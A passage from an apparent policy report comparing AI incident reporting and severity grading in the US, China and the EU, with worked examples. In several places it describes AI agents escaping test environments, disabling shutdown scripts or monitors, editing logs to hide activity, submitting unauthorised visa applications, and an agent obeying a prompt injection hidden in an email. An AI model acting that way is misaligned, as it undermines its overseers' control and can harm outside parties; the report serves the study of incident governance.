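The SEC rule could apply to a developer whose agent compromised the developer's own systems while escaping. The developer would have to judge whether investors would consider the event material, and a very valuable company could plausibly conclude that a small intrusion was not. Privately held developers do not have to make such judgements. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 according to the Associated Press, has had to make them since then.

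Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and it would be the broadest federal duty to report cyberattacks, but companies are still waiting for the rule that puts it into effect. In September, *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the rule should move forward soon, though key details were uncertain. On 10 November it was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Even under a final rule, the government would mainly learn about attacks on infrastructure operators, who may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

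Federal agencies can also act after the fact. As Merken and Scarcella explain, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI by hiding known weaknesses, and the Justice Department could use fraud and computer crime laws against a company that recklessly let its system commit a crime. These powers encourage companies to be careful about what they say, but they do not set a deadline for reporting incidents.

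### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House tried to close the gap with a public statement in October 2026. Anthropic had told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

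The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Donald Trump's new AI task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". They also told companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and to add safeguards to prevent a repeat. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

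The statement lacks most of what makes a reporting duty enforceable. It does not define an incident, so a company cannot tell whether a contained escape or a near miss counts. It sets no deadline more precise than "immediately", and it does not specify what reports should contain or which office should receive them. Curi and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what would happen to a company that did not report.

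The legal basis is also weak. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding between Trump and the leading AI companies but cites no statute. The memorandum appears to be the accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". But the demand covers all AI companies, including any that did not sign.

A company would still take a risk by ignoring the demand. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC. If a company publicly promised to disclose incidents and then concealed one, the FTC might argue that the promise was deceptive, though this theory is untested.

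The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting system for AI companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and other problems. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

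Michael's system does not appear to have had a published definition, form or deadline by early December. In November, the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Those reports would come from victims, whereas Michael's system is meant to collect reports from developers. The federal law that underpins the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

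On 3 December the task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four central goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that one goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is not on the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warn this could hamper work with infrastructure operators. CISA already collects cyber incident reports and helped write the federal guidance on AI incidents, but its absence separates it from the design of the new system.

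### Control incidents in the federal key practices

That guidance came out on 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting. It is voluntary, but it defines the events it covers much more carefully than the task force's demand does. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is particularly relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

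Under the agencies' definition, an event is a control incident if:

- one or more AI agents take significant actions;
- neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.

Those policies may be implicit. For example, an operator that asks an agent to fill in a practice form need not have written "do not submit the real one". The event may occur during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not have to involve hacking. The document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

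A control near miss is a close call that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an agent tries to reach the open internet and the firewall blocks it, the company may have a near miss to examine. The company learns that the agent will try to reach the internet and which safeguard stopped it.

The weakest part of the definition is the word "significant", for which the document gives no measurable threshold. Companies are asked to set their own criteria and severity scores, so two developers could treat the same event differently.

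The NSA's press release describes control incidents differently from the document itself, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A developer that relied on the press release might ignore an escape that it contained inside its own network, although the escape would count as a control incident under the document.

### Why a hijacked agent is a different case

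The document's definition excludes actions that an agent takes on someone's instructions, even an attacker's. For example, the freight agent from the start of this report might read a customer's email containing hidden instructions to send the port's password to an outside address, and obey them. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. The agencies treat the result as an instructed action, and they treat the effects of a backdoor deliberately built into a model the same way.

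The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs. After a prompt injection, engineers would look for the attacker, block similar messages and limit what the agent can do with text from strangers. If the agent found and used the password on its own initiative, there is no attacker, and the problem lies in how the model pursues its goals or in the limits around it. That problem may recur in every product built on the model. Hoefer writes that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary independently can produce similar headlines but are very different events.

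Companies may struggle to apply the distinction in the first hours, when they can see only that an agent is somewhere it should not be. To rule out a hidden instruction, they may need to reconstruct everything the agent read. The agencies say only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves some room for mixed cases. If an attacker tells an agent to copy one file and the agent then takes over the server, the company may have both an intrusion and a control failure to investigate.

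A hijacking that falls outside this definition can still be important. It may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and Michael's planned system is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks too.

The federal definition catches a range of events that SB 53 does not:

| Event | Report required under SB 53? | Classification in the federal key practices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment without instructions and enters another company's network, injuring nobody | No, unless it deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Control incident |
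| A firewall stops an agent that tries to leave its test environment | No, with the same exception | Probably a near miss |
| A model edits its logs to hide forbidden activity from its developer | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Control incident, if significant |
| An attacker hijacks an agent and uses it to steal data, injuring nobody | No, unless a catastrophic risk materialises | Primarily a cybersecurity incident |

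### The ten practices and what companies should tell the government

The document arranges its ten practices in the order in which a company would need them:

- **Prepare:** (1) put technical controls in place; (2) get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** (3) watch for unexpected activity; (4) check that the monitors work, and protect them.
- **Respond:** (5) gather, keep and study the evidence; (6) limit the damage and stop what the agents are doing.
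- **Recover:** (7) test and tighten containment before letting the agents run again.
- **Report:** (8) work with those affected; (9) notify the government; (10) tell the public.

Reporting is the last step and depends on the earlier ones, because a company must notice an escape before it can report it. The agencies advise developers to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and to route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise developers to restrict the channels that agents could use to communicate without authorisation, copy model weights or run a model unobserved, and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security setup.

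Incident detection is a known weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that federal agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost solely on AI for this because researchers have too much data to read themselves. If a monitoring model misses an escape, the company may learn of it only from the victim. The agencies therefore also ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents.

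Companies should rehearse detecting, reporting, responding to and recovering from incidents, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks.

The document recommends that companies tell the government about near misses as well as incidents. Hoefer describes channels for sharing this information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and prepare an after-action report. A developer that followed this advice would have much more to show an investigator than the short statement California requires. But the document gives the government no means of obtaining this material if the developer withholds it.

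Federal guidance of this kind can gain legal force through California's SB 53, which lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Once it does, failing to meet that standard violates state law, even if the federal document is voluntary.

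Cal OES would first have to decide that the October practices meet these conditions. Developers would then have to choose to follow them, and would have little reason to, because the practices cover control incidents and near misses that SB 53 does not require developers to report.

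## What must AI companies report in China?

China has no general law on AI incidents. AI companies there report mainly under cybersecurity law, which treats them as network operators and gives them hours to report an incident, rather than the days usual in the EU and California. A chatbot provider that discovers a large data leak, for example, has four hours to report it. The duty covers damage to networks, systems and data, so a developer may have nothing to report if its model behaves dangerously without causing such damage.

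China's national emergency plan of February 2025 nonetheless lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules written so far mostly address harmful content and security problems, and do little to prevent catastrophes.

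### Which incidents network operators must report

The CAC issued the Measures on National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one. This includes foreign companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The measures therefore cover a company that offers a chatbot to users in China, although they do not mention AI.

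The measures mostly add detail to older duties. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main reporting obligations are in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Cybersecurity Law already required operators to report incidents "according to regulations", and the measures specify the deadlines and recipients.

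According to DLA Piper's summary, a cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be a cyberattack, human action, a vulnerability, a software or hardware defect, or force majeure. A chatbot crash caused by a bug could qualify, but fatal medical advice from a chatbot that is working normally would not fit the definition well, because the advice harms a person but leaves the network intact.

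Operators grade each incident themselves on a four-level scale annexed to the measures, and must report any incident above the lowest level. For example, an incident reaches the second level, called "relatively large", if it leaks the personal information of more than one million people.

### Deadlines and the route to the CAC

The deadline depends on who operates the network and what the incident affects. The CAC set out the reporting chain in a Q&A that Huanqiu republished as *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). The last column below shows the sum of the two deadlines.

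| Case | First report | Relay for the two highest levels | Longest time until the CAC hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident involves critical information infrastructure | Within 1 hour, to the department that oversees the infrastructure's protection and to the police | Within 30 minutes, to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 1.5 hours |
| The operator is a central Party or state department, or a body directly under one | Within 2 hours, to the department's own cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC | 3 hours |
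| Any other operator | Within 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | Within 1 hour, to the CAC | 5 hours |

Most AI companies probably belong in the last row. The first row applies when critical infrastructure is involved, so an AI supplier whose failure disrupts a power grid's control system may have only one hour to report the incident.

The deadlines for relaying reports apply only to "major" and "especially major" incidents. For "relatively large" incidents, the CAC's explanation sets no deadline for the provincial office to inform Beijing. The unofficial English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* omits this restriction, so it appears to require provincial offices to pass on every report within an hour.

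Operators must also follow any reporting rules set by their industry's regulator, and must report to the police if they suspect a crime. For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own trial emergency plan for data security incidents in the sectors it regulates (*工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*). The plan also uses four levels.

### What the reports must contain

The first report identifies the organisation and the affected systems. It describes when and where the incident began or came to light, what kind of incident it is, how much damage it has done, and what the operator has done in response and with what effect. After a ransomware attack, it also gives the amount demanded and the method and date of payment. The operator must then add:

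- how the incident may develop and what further harm it could do;
- a preliminary analysis of the cause;
- leads for investigators, such as possible attackers and the vulnerabilities they used;
- planned next steps and any request for help;
- steps to protect the scene of the incident.

Operators who cannot judge the cause, impact or likely course of a failure within four hours can send the basic facts by then and the rest within 24 hours. They must report significant new findings immediately.

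A final report is due within 30 days after the operator fully resolves the incident. It covers the causes, the response, the actual harm, who was responsible, the corrective action and the lessons learned. A long repair postpones the final report, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice, but the Chinese measures set no interval for updates in the meantime.

Because contractors will discover some incidents, operators must require their cybersecurity and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them about incidents and help with the report. This requirement may not cover a developer that rents its model to an operator, since a model developer does not obviously supply either service.

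If an operator reports late, omits or falsifies information, or hides an incident, and serious harm follows, the measures require the authorities to impose a heavier penalty on the operator and on the individuals responsible. An operator that took reasonable precautions, reduced the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

### Reporting illegal content and misuse

The 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services include a reporting duty specific to AI. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report it to the relevant authorities. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access, keep records, and report the activity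 to the authorities.

Article 14 has no threshold of harm, so a provider that catches a user writing malicious code with its chatbot has to report it even if the code never reaches a victim. California's SB 53 would rarely require a report in such a case. But Article 14 sets no deadline in hours or days. It covers what the model produces and what users do with it, but does not mention a model that takes illegal actions on its own.

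The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a laboratory testing an unreleased model, though the cybersecurity rules still do because the laboratory operates a network.

Legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, the article creates no binding obligations for AI developers. Operators still have a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, and suppliers of network products and services must still report security flaws they find in them. The suppliers' duty might require an AI company to report a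 software vulnerability before anyone has exploited it.

### The TC260 guide on AI emergencies

The most detailed Chinese document on AI incidents is an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2025 after consulting on a draft the previous December. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) describes it as practical guidelines issued by the committee's secretariat. Such guides rank below China's recommended national standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

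The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. It takes its method of classification from a general cybersecurity standard, GB/T 20986-2023, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The categories in that standard are:

1. malicious programs;
2. cyberattacks;
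3. data security incidents;
4. information content incidents;
5. failures of equipment and facilities;
6. operations that break the rules;
7. security hazards;
8. abnormal behaviour, such as unusual access or traffic;
9. force majeure;
10. other incidents.

The guide's AI examples fall mainly under content, data and cyberattacks. A content incident could be a chatbot explaining how to hack a server. Data incidents include leaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data. The cyberattack category covers tampering with the model and flooding a service with traffic until it stops working.

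The standard's "abnormal behaviour" category is meant for network activity, not for models that disobey their developers. A provider could record an escaping agent there if its traffic looked unusual, or under "other", but neither label would show the most important fact, that the model acted without instructions.

The response to an incident has four phases, which resemble those in China's general law on emergencies:

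- **Preparation.** The provider writes plans for each category and level of incident, appoints a response team, trains staff and runs drills. It also maintains keyword lists and a store of knowledge about known risks.
- **Monitoring and warning.** Automated tools watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic, and raise an alert when something looks wrong.
- **Response.** The team grades the incident, activates the right plan, investigates, contains the damage and tests the service before restoring it. Containment can mean retraining the model or suspending the service.
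- **Review.** The provider studies what happened and updates its plans, manuals and training.

Reporting is part of the response phase. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guide calls for immediate reporting of incidents at Levels 1 to 3, where Level 1 is the most severe, and routine reporting of the rest. Level 3 ranks the same on the guide's scale as "relatively large" does in the CAC's measures, so the guide calls for immediate reports starting at the same step as the legal duty.

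The practice guide cannot by itself require companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, although the newsletter AI Safety in China describes it as doing so. A provider that ignored the guide would face penalties only if it also broke the CAC's measures, the Interim Measures or another law. Following the guide could help a provider after an incident, because a rehearsed plan and good logs are evidence of the reasonable precautions that can reduce a penalty.

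### A worked example: a leak from a chatbot provider

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou runs a popular chatbot. At 9:00 on a Monday, an engineer finds that anyone on the internet can open a database of users' names, phone numbers and conversations. The team closes the database and finds records of at least three million people in the part it has checked.

Three million is above the one-million threshold, so the incident is at least "relatively large". If the deadline is counted from when the engineer finds the database, the company must report to the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office by 13:00. It can use the CAC's 12387 hotline, website, email or fax, or one of two channels on the messaging app WeChat. At this stage it describes the systems, the scale of the leak and the steps it has taken, and says that it does not yet know the cause. The provincial office has no fixed deadline for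 telling the CAC.

On Tuesday at 10:00, the team establishes that the database held records of 120 million people. A leak affecting 100 million people or more is "especially major", the highest level, according to the criteria reproduced on the legal website Mondaq. The company must report the new figure at once. The provincial office then has an hour to inform the CAC and must also alert the relevant provincial departments. The CAC could first hear of the leak at about 11:00 on Tuesday, 26 hours after the discovery, even if everyone met their deadlines. If the company had known the full number on Monday morning, the CAC would have heard by 14:00 that day.

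The Personal Information Protection Law also requires the company to notify the authorities responsible for personal data, and the affected users too unless its measures have effectively prevented harm. This duty has no one-million threshold. If there are signs in the access logs that someone copied the data, the company must also report this to the police.

Investigators later find that an employee changed a setting during a software update. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company sends its final report, describing the cause, the harm and the people responsible. The reporting process has worked much as its designers intended. None of it depended on the product being an AI system, so an online shop with the same open database would have sent the same report.

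### What 2026 has added

New Chinese documents in 2026 covered AI agents and companion chatbots but did not change the reporting chain. Regulators finalised rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual friends. According to a commentary on a University of Cologne blog, providers must complete security assessments when, for example, they launch a service, make major technical changes, or pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These assessments bring new and growing services to officials' attention, but their purpose is not to report failures.

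China's work on AI agents is still limited to guidance and proposals. A major standards body published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a voluntary convention on developing agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which include security defences and internal governance but not incident reporting.

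China is also promoting its approach abroad. MIIT was among the Chinese bodies behind the *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft submitted in August 2026 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Like the TC260 guide, the draft concerns generative AI services.

A national AI law still appears to be some way off. Three groups of legal scholars have written model laws, but these have no official status. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press coverage from November, describes official plans for standards covering the whole life of an AI system and for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications. The reports it draws on give no timetable.

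### When a developer's own model acts without instruction

The Chinese authorities know about the most prominent kind of AI failure in 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the CAC's guidance and issued in September, cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, hid what they had done during evaluations, or broke out of isolated test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal could independently form the intention to attack and, in severe cases, cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning.

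The framework is guidance, however, and the binding rules do not define such an event. Suppose an unreleased agent at a Chinese laboratory escapes from its test environment and enters a logistics company's server. The logistics company must report if the damage reaches the "relatively large" level. It is less clear whether the laboratory must, because the measures require operators to report cybersecurity incidents but do not specify whether these include incidents their own software causes on someone else's network. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that the incident occurred at the logistics company. A regulator could answer that the escape exploited a defect in the laboratory's own systems, and that the measures list software defects among the causes of an incident.

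The argument matters only if the damage is large. The CAC's criteria measure leaked records, interrupted services, economic losses and the spread of illegal content. An agent that only reads a few files would score close to zero on all of them, and so would a model that edits its own logs to deceive its developer. Article 14 of the Interim Measures does not cover these cases either, because the model is not yet a public service and no user has misused it. The TC260 guide could have included voluntary reporting, as the US federal practices do, but according to AI Safety in China it does not mention loss of control.

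### How little is public

China's reporting rules are public, but outsiders can learn very little about the reports companies file. None of the 14 articles in the CAC's measures requires the agency to publish reports, summaries or annual totals, and no public count of reports from AI companies appears to exist. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI companies usually meet the four-hour deadline, or how often they grade an incident just below the reporting level. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate rules.

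Visible enforcement tends to concern duties other than reporting. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to the labelling of AI-generated content and to new sector-specific rules.

China is one of many countries with weak arrangements for sharing what regulators learn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Its contributors came from Chinese companies, state institutes and foreign universities. The assessment calls for individual findings to become lessons for other platforms, sectors and regions. A confidential report to a provincial office can provide such lessons only if officials pass on what it contains.

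## How is the severity of an AI incident graded?

Of the three jurisdictions, only China has binding rules that sort AI companies' incidents into several named levels. EU law sets shorter reporting deadlines for some harms than for others, California has a single threshold, and US federal guidance leaves each company to devise its own scores. An event can therefore reach China's top level without meeting California's reporting threshold.

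### China's four levels

The annex to the CAC's measures on cybersecurity incidents sets four severity levels: general, relatively large, major and especially major. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) translates the criteria, which are mostly numerical. Each figure below is the minimum for its level.

| Criterion | Relatively large | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
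| Total failure of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Failure of its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Government or major news website offline | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours (only provincial or central sites) |
| Share of population affected | 30% of a prefecture | 50% of a prefecture | 50% of a province |
| People affected through utilities or transport | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
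| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Illegal content on the homepage of an official or major news site | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Illegal content on the site's other pages | 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Reposts of that content | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Views of that content | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | CNY 5 million | CNY 20 million | CNY 100 million |

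An incident is graded at a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria. If it meets none of the criteria for any level, it is graded "general". A prefecture is the tier of local government below a province, often a large city and its surroundings.

The theft or leak of "important data", a legal category for data that could endanger national security or the public interest, has no numerical threshold. Operators have to judge how seriously it threatens national security and social stability. Each level also has a catch-all clause for other similarly serious threats, so officials can raise the grade of an event that doesn't meet the numerical thresholds.

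Each step up the scale requires a tenfold increase in the number of people whose data is leaked, but only a four- or fivefold increase in financial losses. The top level for financial losses starts at about $14 million, compared with $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

On the official reporting form, the operator gives an initial severity level and the criterion behind it, so officials can check the reasoning. The reporting website lists only the upper three levels, but Yang notes that the measures do not explicitly exempt general incidents, so a cautious company might report those too.

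TC260's guide for generative AI services also has four levels, but grading relies more on judgement. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide* lists three factors from the 2024 draft: how much an incident disrupts operations and data, how much business loss it causes, and how much it harms society. According to MLex, the importance of the affected service and data is a factor in the final guide. A chatbot that supports hospital staff could therefore receive a higher grade than a video-game character that fails for the same two hours. The CAC's annex has a figure for the length of these outages only if the service is critical infrastructure.

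### Deadlines, thresholds and company scores

The EU AI Act has no named levels above "serious incident", but its reporting deadlines rank harms by urgency. The deadline is two days for an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. This order makes sense only as a guide to how fast officials may need to act, since few people would consider an infrastructure breakdown worse than a death.

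European financial law is more precise. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, payment companies and other financial firms, has numerical thresholds for computer failures. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list several of them:

- more than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- two or more EU member states affected;
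- a financial impact above €100,000.

DORA also requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. The AI Act has no equivalent figures and no working rule for combining incidents.

California's SB 53 has a single category, the critical safety incident, and does not grade events within it, apart from setting a shorter deadline for imminent danger. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. It would be serious by most standards but would fall below the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

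The US federal guidance has no common scale. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to prepare criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance. They say severity could depend on what uninstructed actions an agent took and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, but they do not explain how to weigh these factors. If an agent disables its monitor but does no damage, one company could score the event high because of the action, while another could score it low because it had no impact.

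These scores could affect what a company does next, since the agencies write that some of their practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Johnson reports that the agencies also encourage "shut down policies" for deciding when to take a model or test offline. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists plans for updated response guidelines, evidence collection and information sharing, but does not mention a severity scale.

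### Proposals for a common scale

The OECD's definitions could be the basis for an international scale. A grader places an event on the range from hazard to disaster by asking whether harm occurred, how serious it was, and whether a community could cope with it. The definitions give no numbers, although *Name it to tame it* lists geographic scale and quantifiability among the dimensions of harm that matter for identifying incidents.

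The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already uses a severity scale. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads reports from the public AI Incident Database and rates each incident in 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The model's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

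The tracker does not combine the 13 ratings into one grade. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes an earlier version with ten categories, does not claim that the same level is equally bad in every category. A reader therefore cannot use the tracker to decide whether a "catastrophic" privacy breach is worse than physical harm rated at a lower level.

The nuclear industry does grade severity with a single number, using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created in 1990. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *What is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* explains that Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below.

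To rate an event, according to the European Nuclear Society, graders consider its impact on:

- people and the environment;
- the barriers and controls that contain radiation;
- "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that back one another up.

A plant can therefore receive a rating for a failed safeguard even if no radiation reaches anyone.

No published AI scale appears to copy INES level by level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, draws on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would apply to models rather than incidents, but they could still help officials grade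 an incident, because the theft of a high-hazard model would be more serious than the theft of a harmless one.

Other proposals grade loss of control itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) has three severity classes and matches each with containment measures, which range from cutting network connections to shutting down power infrastructure. The measures also depend on whether an AI system deliberately undermined human control or the loss was accidental.

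Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. A reviewer applies them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. The reviewer normally escalates an incident only if it reaches one of the top two levels of a five-level harm scale and spreads across borders. But the reviewer escalates at once, even without confirmed harm, if a model helps someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights are copied out of secure storage, or if the developer loses control of it.

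Gomez and colleagues' framework also groups incidents that share a root cause. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 out of 5, so grading them separately would understate the total harm. They are inconsistent about the combined score. In one passage they put it at 4 or 5, but in another they report 3 in several categories, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity.

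Harms with no clear beginning or end are hard to grade as incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such cases they suggest setting a tolerable rate, monitoring the actual rate, and escalating when it changes abnormally, as financial firms do for fraud.

### One incident on every scale

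Suppose an outsider breaks into a frontier developer's servers and copies the weights of its best model. The intrusion also takes the model offline, and a payment service that depends on it fails completely for six hours, leaving two million users unable to make payments through it. The failure injures nobody, no personal information leaks, and engineers fully restore the service. Assume each set of rules applies to the companies involved, even Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet bind anyone.

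| Scale | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| China: CAC annex | Especially major if the payment service is critical infrastructure; possibly only general if it is not | Six hours of total failure |
| China: TC260 guide | Probably one of the middle two levels | A judgement about importance, losses and social harm |
| EU: Article 73 | Probably not a serious incident | Engineers could reverse the disruption |
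| EU: Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day deadline | Theft of the weights |
| EU: DORA | Above the threshold for clients affected | Two million users |
| California: SB 53 | Below the threshold | No death or injury |
| US: federal key practices | Cybersecurity incident; no common score | An outsider directed the theft |
| OECD definitions | AI incident, but not a serious one | The disruption was temporary |
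| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A separate rating for each type of harm; negligible for physical harm | The harm described in reports |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Escalate | Theft of the weights |

In China the grade depends mainly on whether the payment service is critical infrastructure. Yang translates the criterion for the top grade as "over 6 hours", but the CAC's 2023 draft of the annex uses a Chinese term that normally includes the number, so exactly six hours should qualify. If only the infrastructure's main functions had failed, the incident would be graded major.

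If the service is not critical infrastructure, the two million users may not raise the grade, because the draft's criterion for utilities and transport lists water, electricity, gas, oil, heating and travel, but not payments. The users would count if they lived close together. For example, two million people in a prefecture of five million are 40% of its population, which puts the incident in the "relatively large" grade. If they were spread across the country, the grade would depend on the financial losses, or on whether officials treated the stolen weights as important data.

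The European rules apply to different parts of the same event. Article 73 covers the harm from the outage, which was temporary, while the Code's five-day deadline applies to the theft. Separately, the number of affected clients at the payment company would be 20 times DORA's threshold.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 covers the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote a broader definition that includes property damage, but it comes from the law's whistleblower protections.

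The theft would probably get a rating on a scale like INES, because a barrier around the model failed. But nobody has defined the levels of such a scale for AI, so any number would be a guess.

The grades differ largely because the rules have different purposes. China's measures protect networks, so a long outage can receive the highest grade. California's law mainly covers catastrophes, so a six-hour payments outage falls far below its threshold. The EU's Code covers the most capable models, and a stolen copy of one is a problem even if the thief has not used it yet.

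### When a model escapes and nothing breaks

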